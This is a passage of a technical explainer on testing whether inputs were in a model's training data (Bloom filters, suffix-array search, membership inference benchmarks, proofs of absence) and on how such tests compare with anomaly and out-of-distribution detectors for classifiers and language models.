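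A small filter might have an array of 12 bits, numbered 0 to 11, and three hash functions. Storing "Siamese" sets bits 1, 4 and 9, and storing "Sphynx" sets bits 3, 4 and 11. If the positions for "lion" are 1, 3 and 7, the filter correctly reports it absent, because bit 7 is still 0. If the positions for "Manx" are 1, 3 and 11, the filter wrongly reports it present, because storing "Siamese" and "Sphynx" set all three bits.

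"Absent" is therefore certain for that exact string. Storing it would have set all of its bits to 1, and nothing sets them back to 0. The rate of false "present" reports depends on how full the array is. After n units, the chance that a given bit is still 0 is (1 − 1/m)^(kn), or about e^(−kn/m). An input that nobody stored passes the test only if all k of its bits are 1, which has a probability of about

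(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

With 10 bits per unit and 7 hash functions, this is (1 − e^(−0.7))^7, or 0.8%. A billion units then take up 1.25 GB.

For a warning system, a false "present" is more dangerous than a false "absent", because it suppresses the alarm on an input that was not in the training data, while a false "absent" only causes a needless alarm. The Bloom filter makes only false "present" errors, at a rate f that the builder can choose. It flags a share 1 − f of all absent inputs, familiar and unfamiliar alike, so this factor cancels out of the odds calculation, and an alarm still multiplies the odds by 1/M. The errors only lower the detection rate. In the warehouse example, where 100 of 100,000 inputs were unfamiliar, an f of 0.8% means missing about one of the 100.

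The loss is larger when an input contains many units. A request of 400 characters contains 351 overlapping 50-character runs. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match, and a single match is enough to clear the request, the filter will wrongly clear about 30% of requests that have no true match.

The filter that Marone and Van Durme built for the Pile avoids this by looking for chains of matches. It uses about 14 bits for each 50-character unit and occupies 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the text. They designed it for a false-present rate of 1 in 1,000 and measured 7 in 10,000 on *New York Times* articles written after the Pile was complete. The matches in these articles were all isolated, whereas a document from the Pile produces a long chain. They therefore count a document as present only if its longest chain covers more than 90% of it. On a small test set of about 5,500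 words, this rule separated Pile text from the newspaper articles without error.

To save space, the filter stores only consecutive 50-character tiles of each document, but it tests a new input at every offset. A string copied from the Pile must be at least 99 characters long to guarantee that it contains a whole tile. A shorter string may not contain one, and the filter then reports it absent although it is in the Pile. Many requests to an assistant are shorter than 99 characters. Storing the 50-character run that starts at every character would fix this for strings of 50 characters or more, but would take about 50 times the space. For short requests, storing each whole request as one unit takes less space.

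A Bloom filter also cannot show where a match comes from. *StarCoder* therefore uses a 26 GB filter for a quick first check on code the model has written, and a full search index to investigate the matches.

### Searching trillions of tokens

A *suffix array* can find a run of text of any length and show how often and where it occurs. It lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all the places where "the cat sat" begins are next to each other. The search finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, and the count is the number of entries from the first to the last, inclusive. Finding each end takes about 40 halvings for a trillion positions.

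*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexed 5 trillion tokens of open training text in this way. A single machine indexed a 1.4-trillion-token collection within that text in about two days. OLMoTrace uses an extended version of the same software to find the longest runs of tokens that a model's answer shares with the training data, and a builder could apply the same search to the input instead. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index, which it builds 18 times faster than the best earlier software for that type of index.

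Changing one word breaks an exact match. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search program that allows for replaced, added or missing words. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words. It builds phrases similar to the query one word at a time and discards any that do not occur in the text, which keeps the number of candidates manageable. It found benchmark questions in training data that exact searches had missed. But like coarse groups, looser matching can treat inputs as similar when they need different answers. The program gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62, where 1 is identical, although a question about who won gold has a different answer from one about who won bronze.

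| Tool | What it finds | Text searched | Storage | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Portraits | Exact 50-character runs | The Pile (0.89 TB) | 27 GB | 0.015 s per document |
| Infini-gram | Exact runs of any length, with counts | 1.4 trillion tokens | About 10 TB | Under 0.02 s per count |
| OLMoTrace | Longest exact runs in an answer | 4.6 trillion tokens | 40 TB of disk | 4.5 s per answer |
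| SoftMatcha 2 | Near matches | 1.4 trillion tokens | 21.6 TB | Under 0.3 s for 95% of searches |

These figures come from different machines and different kinds of query, so they show only the rough scale. A developer who already holds the data needs little computation to index it. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a full-text index of 8.6 trillion tokens, built with off-the-shelf software and less than 0.1% of the computation used to train the models.

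### Near-duplicates and what counts as a match

A common rule counts a text as present if it shares an n-gram with the training data. No single n-gram length works well, and developers choose different ones. OpenAI used 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta used 8 tokens for Llama 3.

Almost all short n-grams in new text also appear in the training data. Liu, Min and colleagues compared held-out documents with 360 billion tokens of Pile text, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with them. At more than 90% of positions in the held-out documents, the four preceding tokens occurred in the same order somewhere in the training text. At half of the positions, the six preceding tokens did. A rule that accepts any input sharing one run of five tokens with the training data would therefore accept nearly any paragraph.

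If the n-gram is long, the lookup finds no match for some texts that the model can reproduce word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

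When the researchers deleted only exact 50-token copies, the new models still completed up to 40% of the sequences word for word. When they deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the models still completed about 1%. The researchers searched the original data for a random selection of the sequences that the models could still complete, and found near-copies of every one. After the strictest deletion, the completed sequences were more often predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. An exact 50-token lookup would have flagged all of these sequences as out-of-distribution, although the model had learned them well enough to reproduce them.

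Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much a near-copy contributes to such learning. They generated sequences of 100 tokens and continued training four small language models on text containing each original and several altered copies. They measured how easily one could tell from a model's behavior that it had seen the original, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A copy with 10 tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with 50 tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.13 to 0.19.

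Near-copies are also common in real data. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, searched SlimPajama, a training collection whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 at a distance of 10 edits and over 20,000 at a distance of 50. An exact search easily misses such copies. *Mosaic Memory* found that four replacements spread evenly over 100 tokens are enough to defeat a search for shared runs of 50. Renaming variables in code has a similar effect. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace ranked the true source of renamed snippets of more than 15 tokens far lower than a competing method did, because every new name interrupts the match.

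In the 2026 experiments, the models' memory depended mainly on shared tokens, and choosing replacement words that preserved the meaning helped only slightly. This may not hold for stronger models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact copies as models become more capable. If so, a search for shared words will needlessly flag more inputs for a strong model than for a weak one.

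A better match rule scores an input by how much of it the matches cover and how close they are. An input that shares 90% of its tokens with one training document should be handled differently from one whose only match is a stock phrase. The builder can set a cutoff on this score instead of treating any shared n-gram as proof that the input is familiar.

### Proving absence to an outsider

A developer may want to show a customer or regulator that an input was absent from the training data without revealing the data. This is possible with a cryptographic *commitment*, which *ZKBoost* (2026) describes as binding someone to a particular value while keeping that value hidden. One way to use it is the following:

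1. Hash every training record and sort the hashes.
2. Hash them in neighbouring pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one value remains. Publish that value.
3. To show that an input is absent, reveal the two neighbouring entries between which its hash would fall, along with the intermediate hashes that connect each entry to the published value.

The outsider recomputes the published value from each of the two entries and checks that they are next to each other. If the list is sorted, an input that would fall between them cannot be in it. The developer can't alter the list afterwards without changing the published value. For a list of 3.2 billion documents, the size of OLMo 2's training data, checking each entry requires 32 intermediate hashes, or about one kilobyte.

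A dishonest developer could commit to an unsorted list and hide the input out of place, so an auditor or a further cryptographic proof has to confirm that the list is sorted. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) uses a related construction for people who have asked a company to delete their data. The company makes a new commitment at each round of training and proves that it has not put the deleted records back.

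A proof of this kind covers only the exact record. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues took a text of about 1,000 characters and created up to 2,000 garbled copies, replacing about half of the tokens in each with random ones. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters completed the original word for word. Its developer could still prove that the original text was not in the training data.

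The outsider also cannot be sure that the developer trained the model on the committed list and nothing else. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows how an owner could take the log of a training run and replace every batch containing a disputed item with one that leaves it out. The result is a plausible history of training without the item, even if the real training included it.

A *zero-knowledge proof of training* would close this gap by proving that a stated procedure produced the model from the committed data, without revealing the data or the model. Such proofs are still too slow for large models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites a method that takes up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

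Their own method, which needs less computation, keeps a signed record of every update, with hashes of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the model's parameters, and re-runs a random selection of updates to check them. For a 2-billion-parameter model, it lengthened training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. An outsider can use the record to check that a given item was absent from the training data, but only with access to the model's weights, which most users of commercial models don't have. The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the disguised program that signs the record.

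The committed list or signed record has to cover every stage of training. If it covers only pretraining, the developer could still have fine-tuned the model on the disputed item.

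## Asking the trained model whether it saw the input

A company that licenses a language model usually gets no training records to search, so it has to rely on membership inference. Privacy researchers developed most of the methods and call them attacks, because a successful one reveals something about the people in the data. For example, an outsider who can tell that someone's record helped train a hospital's model learns that the person was a patient there.

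Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, describe the game that researchers use to measure such methods. A coin toss decides whether the tester receives a random member of the training set or a new example from the same source. The tester sees the example and the frozen model, and guesses which it was. (A later section deals with models that change over time.)

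### From a loss threshold to RMIA

A model's *loss* on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the simplest method classifies an input as a member of the training set if its loss is below some threshold.

Computing the loss requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict, and the right answer. In a text, the right answer at each point is the next word. But when a cat classifier receives a new photograph, nobody has labelled it yet, so a monitor has to use the model's top label instead. The loss threshold then becomes a threshold on the model's confidence.

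The method also misclassifies easy unseen inputs as members of the training set. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a Siamese cat gets a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. Two common corrections for text are meant to account for this. The zlib method compares the model's loss with the text's size after ordinary file compression, which is small for repetitive text. Min-K% averages the loss over only the least likely words.

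A more thorough correction is to measure how hard the input is for other models. LiRA (Carlini et al., 2022) does this with *reference models*, which the tester trains on data from the same source, half with the input and half without it. Suppose the models trained on a certain photograph give "Siamese" an average probability of 0.95, and the others give it 0.60. If the model under test gives 0.93, the photograph was probably in its training data. For an easy photograph, both groups would give about 0.98, and the comparison would be uninformative.

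An alarm can't use LiRA in this form, since every new input would need its own set of reference models. A version that uses only models trained without the input takes less compute, but it is much weaker. When Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the full version had an AUC of 0.72 with 254 reference models, and the reduced version had 0.55 with 127.

Their own method, RMIA, gets more out of the cheap setting by adding a second comparison, with other examples from the same source. For an input x and a comparison example z, it computes

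[Pr(x|θ)/Pr(x)] / [Pr(z|θ)/Pr(z)].

Here θ is the model under test, and Pr(x|θ) is the probability it gives to the right answer for x. Pr(x) is the average probability that models of this kind give to the same answer, not a measure of how common x is. The tester estimates Pr(x) from reference models that never saw x, then raises the estimate slightly because models that did see x would usually give a higher probability. The first bracket measures how much better the tested model does on x than comparable models do, and the second measures the same for z. By Bayes' rule, the whole ratio estimates how much more likely training was to produce this model with x in the training set than with z in its place.

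The procedure is then:

1. Compute the ratio for x and each of many comparison examples z.
2. Take the share of comparison examples for which the ratio is at least γ, a number of 1 or more.
3. Call x a member if this share is at least β.

Here is an invented example for the cat classifier, with γ = 1 and the scaling left out:

| Photograph | Tested model | Reference average | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
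| x: Siamese, half hidden by a curtain | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 |
| z₁: sharp picture of a Persian | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| z₂: sharp picture of a Sphynx | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| z₃: blurred Manx | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| z₄: Abyssinian seen from behind | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.76 |

The Siamese has a higher quotient than three of the four comparison photographs, so its score is 0.75. A loss threshold would rank it below both sharp pictures, although the tested model does no better on those than any other model would. When γ is 1, the test mistakes a fraction of about 1 − β of non-members for members. A tester who accepts a 10% rate of such errors would set β to 0.9 and would not call this photograph a member, because its score is lower than that. In practice the tester needs many more than four comparison examples. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that 2,500 worked nearly as well as 25,000.

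RMIA had an AUC of 0.69 on CIFAR-10 with one reference model and 0.72 with 127. The higher score matches the full version of LiRA, but it still means that a random non-member outranks a random member more than a quarter of the time. *TDDBench* (Zhu, Yang and Lian, 2025) compared 21 methods on 13 datasets. Methods with reference models generally performed best and required the most computation, and many methods did poorly on non-image data.

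### Confident members and confident non-members

A privacy auditor wants to avoid calling a non-member a member, so papers report how many members a method finds when it wrongly includes almost no non-members. With 127 reference models, RMIA found 4.2% of CIFAR-10 members while wrongly including 0.01% of non-members. Attack-P, the simplest method in the comparison, found 0.01% of members. It uses no reference models, only a loss threshold that the tester sets using other examples from the source.

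A warning system raises an alarm when it classifies an input as a non-member, so it needs high confidence in that verdict to avoid flagging familiar inputs. If it flagged everything that RMIA did not confidently identify as a member, it would flag about 96% of the training images at the setting above. Its threshold has to be near the other end of the scale, where nearly all familiar inputs pass and only the least member-like inputs trigger an alarm. The AUC is the same in both directions because it is computed over all pairs of members and non-members, but the figures for confident "member" verdicts are a poor guide to how an alarm will perform.

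Zarifzadeh and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 classifiers under conditions closer to those of a warning system, using non-members from CINIC-10, a collection with the same ten classes but many images from other sources. Attack-P's AUC, which had been only 0.58 on non-members from CIFAR-10 itself, was high in this test because the classifiers were less confident on the images from other sources. RMIA also did well, with an AUC at least 21% higher than that of Attack-R, another method that uses reference models. The version of LiRA that takes less compute was hardly better than chance.

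Attack-P still found few members when it had to exclude nearly all of the foreign images. Some of those images must therefore have received as much confidence as the easiest training images, just as the lion received 98% for "Abyssinian". An alarm based on confidence will miss these images at any threshold. The experiment also doesn't test the lion's main difficulty, the lack of a correct label, because every CINIC-10 image belongs to one of the ten classes.

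### When the non-members come from another source

The jump in Attack-P's AUC would be a serious flaw in a privacy audit. The game requires members and non-members from the same source, but researchers who test a finished model often lack non-members from that source and take them from another. A method can then do well by recognising which source an input came from.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed that Min-K% had been separating old Wikipedia articles from new ones in its original test. That test used WikiMIA, a benchmark with older articles as members and articles written after the models' training as non-members. The AUC for the Pythia language models was about 0.7. Maini and colleagues repeated the test with Wikipedia articles from the Pile, Pythia's training collection, using articles randomly held out of training as non-members. The AUC fell to about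 0.5. When they returned to WikiMIA and replaced all the members with held-out articles that Pythia had never seen, the AUC was again about 0.7.

The same problem affects image models. Earlier studies of CLIP reported nearly perfect results, typically using images from LAION as members and from other collections as non-members. Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, repeated this design, then trained a new CLIP model on 400 million image–caption pairs after holding back a random part of the same collection. The table gives the AUC of several methods in each setting, for CLIP models of the same size.

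| Method | Non-members from other collections | Non-members from the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the caption only, without the model | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of image and caption in CLIP | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Classifier trained on known non-members and likely members | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Average similarity with random parts of the network switched off | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Gomez's method, based on loss and gradients | 0.89 | 0.53 |

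The first method never runs CLIP, so it cannot detect anything about CLIP's training. It works in the first column because the collections' captions differ in style. Switching off random parts of the network is a standard technique for OOD detection, which fits Gomez's view that the older studies had been measuring OOD detection all along.

In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) ran similar checks on benchmarks for newer models that take both images and text. They trained small classifiers on simple properties of the files, such as image texture, without querying the models. On three image benchmarks with published results, these classifiers had AUCs of 0.99 or more, while the best published attacks, which query the models, had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.94. One benchmark, LAION-MI, mostly passed the check.

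Gomez also offers a reason so little signal remains once the sources match. In a training set of N examples, each one contributes about 1/N of every update. Over T passes, its total effect on the parameters is therefore at most proportional to T/N, and so is its possible advantage in CLIP similarity over an unseen pair. With T fixed at 32, the measured advantage shrank tenfold for each tenfold increase in N. The AUC of the similarity method was 0.94 for 4 million pairs, 0.63 for 40 million and 0.51 for 400 million. The argument applies only to methods that use the overall similarity of image and caption, and does not rule out strong memorization of particular details.

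In *OLMo-Detect* (October 2026), the most careful test on language models so far, Shi, Xiang and colleagues used the published training data of OLMo 2 to build matched sets of members and non-members from nine kinds of text. Within each kind, they matched the two sets for wording, and for date and quality where they could. They rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-word runs occurred in the training data. As a check, they trained a classifier to tell members from non-members by the words alone, and it did no better than chance.

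Fifteen methods that need no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.58 on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best was zlib, one of the oldest, with 0.68, and three methods that learn from labelled examples did no better. Larger models were only slightly easier to test, with an average AUC of 0.56 for the smallest and 0.61 for the largest.

Curated mathematics problems were easier to detect than other text. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the better methods had an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.59 for text outside the curated mathematics sets. The number of copies in the training data does not explain the difference, since some web text occurred more often and was harder to detect.

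Weak evidence about single texts can add up over many. Maini and colleagues combined the scores of several methods and compared 1,000 suspect texts with texts from the same source that the model had certainly not seen. For every part of the Pile they tried, this distinguished training texts from held-out ones, with no false positives when both sets were held out. A company could use such a test to find out whether a whole archive of manuals was in the training data, but not whether a single new request was.

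### What an alarm can take from this

A perfect membership inference method would make a poor out-of-distribution alarm for photographs because it would flag nearly every new one, as a lookup in the training data does. A more useful alarm would score new photographs of house cats the same as old ones and score photographs of lions differently. Attack-P comes closer to this than RMIA does because it is worse at membership inference. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, a privacy paper, similarly suggests that membership inference may be better suited to separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution data.

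A change of source does not always move the score in the direction that would trigger an alarm. Shi and colleagues made a second version of their benchmark for seven of the nine kinds of text. It kept the non-members but replaced the matched members with random training texts of the same kind, so the two sets differed in wording, date or quality. On average, the largest change in a method's AUC was 0.22, compared with the 0.08 by which the average method had beaten chance on matched texts. The methods' scores evidently depend more on a text's source than on whether it was in the training data.

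On web pages about mathematics, the change raised the AUC of perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of zlib by 0.31. (Perplexity is another form of the loss and is also used as an anomaly score.) Under zlib, the non-members therefore looked more like members than before, so an alarm that relied on a low membership score would have been less likely to flag them, even though they now differed more from the members.

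Machine-written text has the same effect on most methods. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) had the language model Llama 3.1 continue the first 30 tokens of Wikipedia articles that were not in the training data of GPT-Neo, an older model. When these continuations replaced the human-written non-members, the AUC of the loss threshold on GPT-Neo fell from 0.66 to 0.20. This means that in 80% of pairs, the test rated the machine-written text as more likely to be training data than a real training article. Language models write by choosing likely words, and other language models assign high probability to the same words. Zlib was again an exception, but this time its AUC improved, from 0.62 to 0.75.

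When an assistant starts to receive requests from other programs, an alarm based on loss might go off less often than before, even though the source of the inputs is new. The builder could also flag unusually high scores, though this would cause more false alarms. Either way, the builder should test the method on samples from the sources likely to cause trouble, and on new inputs of a familiar kind as well as training data. A published AUC for membership inference can't replace either test.

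### Whether a false-positive rate can be known

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these methods cannot serve as proof. Proving that an input x was in the training data requires showing that the test result would be unlikely if x had not been. Let T(f, x) be the score of x on a model f, and let S be the set of scores that count as "member". The false-positive rate is the probability that T(f, x) falls in S, taken over all the models f that the developer might have trained without x. Measuring it would require training many such models, but an outsider has only one model and does not know the rest of its training data.

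Researchers usually keep the one model and measure how often S contains the scores of other known non-members. Zhang and colleagues use an artificial case to show how misleading this can be. In it, half of all training runs without x give x a loss of 0 and the other half give it a loss of 1, while every other non-member always has a loss of 1. If a loss below 0.5 counts as "member", the true false-positive rate for x is 50%, but the estimate from the other non-members is zero.

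Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts, as Maini and colleagues propose, does not solve the problem either. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". Even if a developer removed every passage of the books from the training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the printed text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because the web is full of reviews and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter.

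People who can prepare the data in advance can use a sound method. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article, then check whether a model ranks the true number among the most likely 1% of all possible numbers. A model that was not trained on that number would do so at most 1% of the time. This method does not help with an arbitrary input that arrives after training.

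The objection matters much less for an alarm than for a lawsuit. An alarm's false alarm rate concerns a single fixed model, so the builder can measure it on new inputs from the training distribution without retraining anything. The result is an average and doesn't guarantee anything about a particular input, but an alarm doesn't need that guarantee. (A later section covers how to set the threshold and limit the share of alarms that are false.) The Harry Potter case even supports using the test as an alarm. The model has learned about Harry Potter from other texts, so an alarm that doesn't go off on the book may well be right, even though the book was never in the training data.

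### Whether the weights determine membership

Even full access to a model's parameters may not be enough to determine what was in its training set. For example, suppose a model's only parameter is the average of its training data. The sets {2, 4, 6} and {3, 4, 5} both give 4, so we can't tell from the trained model whether it saw 2.

Each training step updates a neural network's parameters using an average over a small batch of examples, and two different batches can produce almost the same update. Thudi and colleagues called this *forgeability*. They proved that, for batches from the same source, the probability of finding a near match approaches 1 as the batches grow. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, for certain well-behaved loss functions, replacing a training example with a very distant one can leave the model nearly unchanged if both examples push the parameters in nearly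 the same direction.

The rewritten training logs described earlier rely on this. The owner finds each replacement batch by sampling many candidates and keeping the one whose update is closest to the original batch's. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* reports that the resulting logs passed as valid for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10.

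Whether a forged update is "passed as valid" depends on how much error the checker tolerates. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, summarize a proof by Baluta and colleagues that the existing forging methods can never reproduce an update exactly. Baluta and colleagues conclude that a checker should accept no error. Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because computers round numbers, and different hardware may add them in a different order and get a slightly different sum. They measured these harmless differences and found that the errors from forging were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a checker who knows the normal size of the differences can detect the forgery.

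Suliman and colleagues leave open whether a better forger could succeed. For simple networks, finding another batch that produces exactly the same update means solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. Most of these solutions are not valid images because their pixel values fall outside the permitted range, and they conjecture that finding a valid one is computationally infeasible.

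All of these checks also need a log of the training run with its intermediate parameters. A tester who has only the finished model can't run them, and has to treat any conclusion about whether an input was in the training data as probabilistic.

The ambiguity is greatest for typical examples, where it matters least for an alarm. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* could not produce valid logs for outliers, and proves that doing so is impossible for linear models. No combination of ordinary examples has the same effect on the parameters as a very unusual example. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that removing an atypical image from the training set often changes a network's answer on that image, while removing a typical one has little effect. A photograph of a lion in the cat classifier's training set would probably have left a detectable trace, but the trained model could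 be almost the same with or without one more photograph of a Siamese on a sofa.

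## How anomaly detection answers a different question

A photograph in the training set can look unlike everything else there, and a photograph that is absent can closely resemble thousands that are present. A membership test separates present inputs from absent ones, and an anomaly detector separates typical inputs from atypical ones. Together these distinctions give four kinds of input, and the cat-breed classifier could receive all of them:

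| | Typical | Atypical |
|---|---|---|
| **Present in the training set** | A training photograph of a Siamese on a sofa | The only training photograph of a Sphynx in a knitted jumper |
| **Absent from the training set** | A photograph an owner took this morning of her Siamese on a sofa | A photograph of a lion |

Ideally, only the lion would trigger a warning. A lookup flags the lion but also this morning's Siamese. An anomaly detector accepts the Siamese but flags the Sphynx, even though the training set labels its breed. That mistake matters little for photographs, because the same file seldom comes back, but it could matter more for a warehouse robot. If the robot's training included only one fire drill, an anomaly detector would flag the same states at the next drill, although the training records contain the right response.

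An atypical training example may also be mislabeled. Suppose one owner uploaded a picture of a raccoon labeled as a Maine Coon. If the classifier is given that picture again, a lookup finds it in the training data and raises no alarm, even though the classifier may well have memorized the wrong label. An anomaly detector would probably flag the picture, which would be useful here.

Neither anomaly detection nor a training-data lookup deals well with an unfamiliar input that looks typical. In the parable about the tanks, an American tank in the sun combines two things that are common in the training pictures. Most anomaly detectors would accept it, although the training data don't determine its label. A lookup would flag the picture, but only because it flags every new one.

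The two tests agree when the training set covers its source thoroughly. If an input has probability p under the training distribution, the chance that it is missing from n independent training examples is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

With 100,000 examples, an input with a probability of one in 10,000 is missing from the training data only about 0.005% of the time, while one with a probability of one in 10 million is missing 99% of the time. A lookup therefore behaves like a noisy anomaly detector that flags inputs with probabilities below about 1/n. If few inputs have probabilities near 1/n, as with the robot's coarse readings, the lookup will nearly always agree with a detector that measures probabilities exactly and uses the same threshold. Each photograph has a probability far below 1/n, so a lookup flags them all as anomalies.

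If the source can produce only a finite number of inputs, the two tests come to agree completely as n grows and the detector's threshold falls towards zero. The records then contain every input the source can produce, so both tests flag only inputs that could not have come from it.

### From a lookup to a distance

A *nearest-neighbour distance* replaces the lookup's yes or no with a graded score. Let φ(x) be a list of numbers, called *features*, that describes an input x. The score is

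r_k(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x_(k))‖,

where x_(k) is the k-th closest training example. If the features are the raw input and k is 1, the score is zero exactly when x is in the training set. A lookup is then the special case that flags every score above zero.

Suppose a single invented feature describes each photograph. Four training photographs of Siamese cats have the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and the photograph of the Sphynx in a jumper has the value 4.0.

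| Photograph | Feature | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese from the training set | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sphynx from the training set | 4.0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| This morning's Siamese | 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lion | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

Flagging every input with r₁ above 0 gives the same alarms as the lookup, for this morning's Siamese and the lion. Flagging every input with r₂ above 1 gives the same alarms as an anomaly detector, for the Sphynx and the lion. Flagging every input with r₁ above 1 gives an alarm only for the lion. But with k = 1, a single mislabelled raccoon in the training data lets every similar raccoon pass. A larger k prevents this by requiring several similar training examples, but it also causes more alarms on rare inputs that the training data do cover.

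Raw pixels make poor features, because a small shift in a cat's position changes most of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) instead used the values in a classifier's last layer before the output, scaled to a common length. They trained the classifier on CIFAR-10, set k to 50 and tested the method on five other image collections. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected 71% of the foreign images on average, compared with 42% for a threshold on the classifier's confidence. When they trained the network with a loss that pulls images of the same class together, the method detected 89%.

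When the distance is measured between a network's features, a distance of zero no longer proves that an image was in the training data, because the network can give different images the same features. The network may also give the lion features close to those of the Abyssinians.

### Other anomaly scores

The *Mahalanobis distance* compares an input with a summary of the training set instead of with individual examples:

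d(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread. For uncorrelated features, a deviation of 6 adds 9 to the score if the standard deviation is 2, but only 0.25 if it is 12.

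The Mahalanobis distance needs much less storage than the nearest-neighbour method, but it works best if each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun and colleagues tested this assumption on their network's features and rejected it. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, it detected 91% of photographs of house numbers but only 17% of photographs of places, both at a 5% false alarm rate.

*Likelihood* scores come from a generative model, which learns to estimate the probability p(x) of an input under the training distribution. The detector flags inputs for which the estimate is low. For text, the usual version is perplexity,

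exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1))),

where w_1 to w_T are the tokens. If a language model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A detector flags texts with high perplexity.

*Activation patterns* come closest to a lookup inside the network. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that stores which neurons in a layer near the output were on for each training image the network classified correctly. The monitor warns that a decision is "not based on the training data" if the new image's pattern differs in more than γ positions from every pattern stored for the predicted class. Setting γ to 0 gives an exact lookup of patterns.

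Cheng and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a layer of 40 neurons. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images, and multiplying out their figures gives the share of those errors that the monitor caught:

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

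The validation images came from the same source as the training images, so the missing mass for exact patterns was about 7.7%, far lower than for exact photographs. Looser matching, like coarser groups in a lookup, made each alarm more likely to be right but caused the monitor to miss more errors. The experiment used only ordinary digits, so it doesn't measure how well the monitor detects foreign images.

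*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a later variant that uses the range of each neuron's values in training. If the monitor checks each neuron separately, it also accepts combinations of values that never occurred together.

### Why a foreign image can have a higher likelihood

A generative model can assign higher likelihoods to images unlike its training data than to the training images, even though likelihood seems the most principled of these scores because it directly estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues reported this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a generative model that can compute exact likelihoods, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then tested it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN.

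They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. The average was 3.39 for the training images, 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 for the house numbers. A small colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so the log-likelihood of the average house number was about 3,300 bits higher than that of the average new CIFAR-10 image. A detector that flags low likelihood would have flagged the new CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood. However, Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

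Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to pixel variance. House-number images have a similar average pixel value to CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they lie nearer the centre of the distribution, where the density is high.

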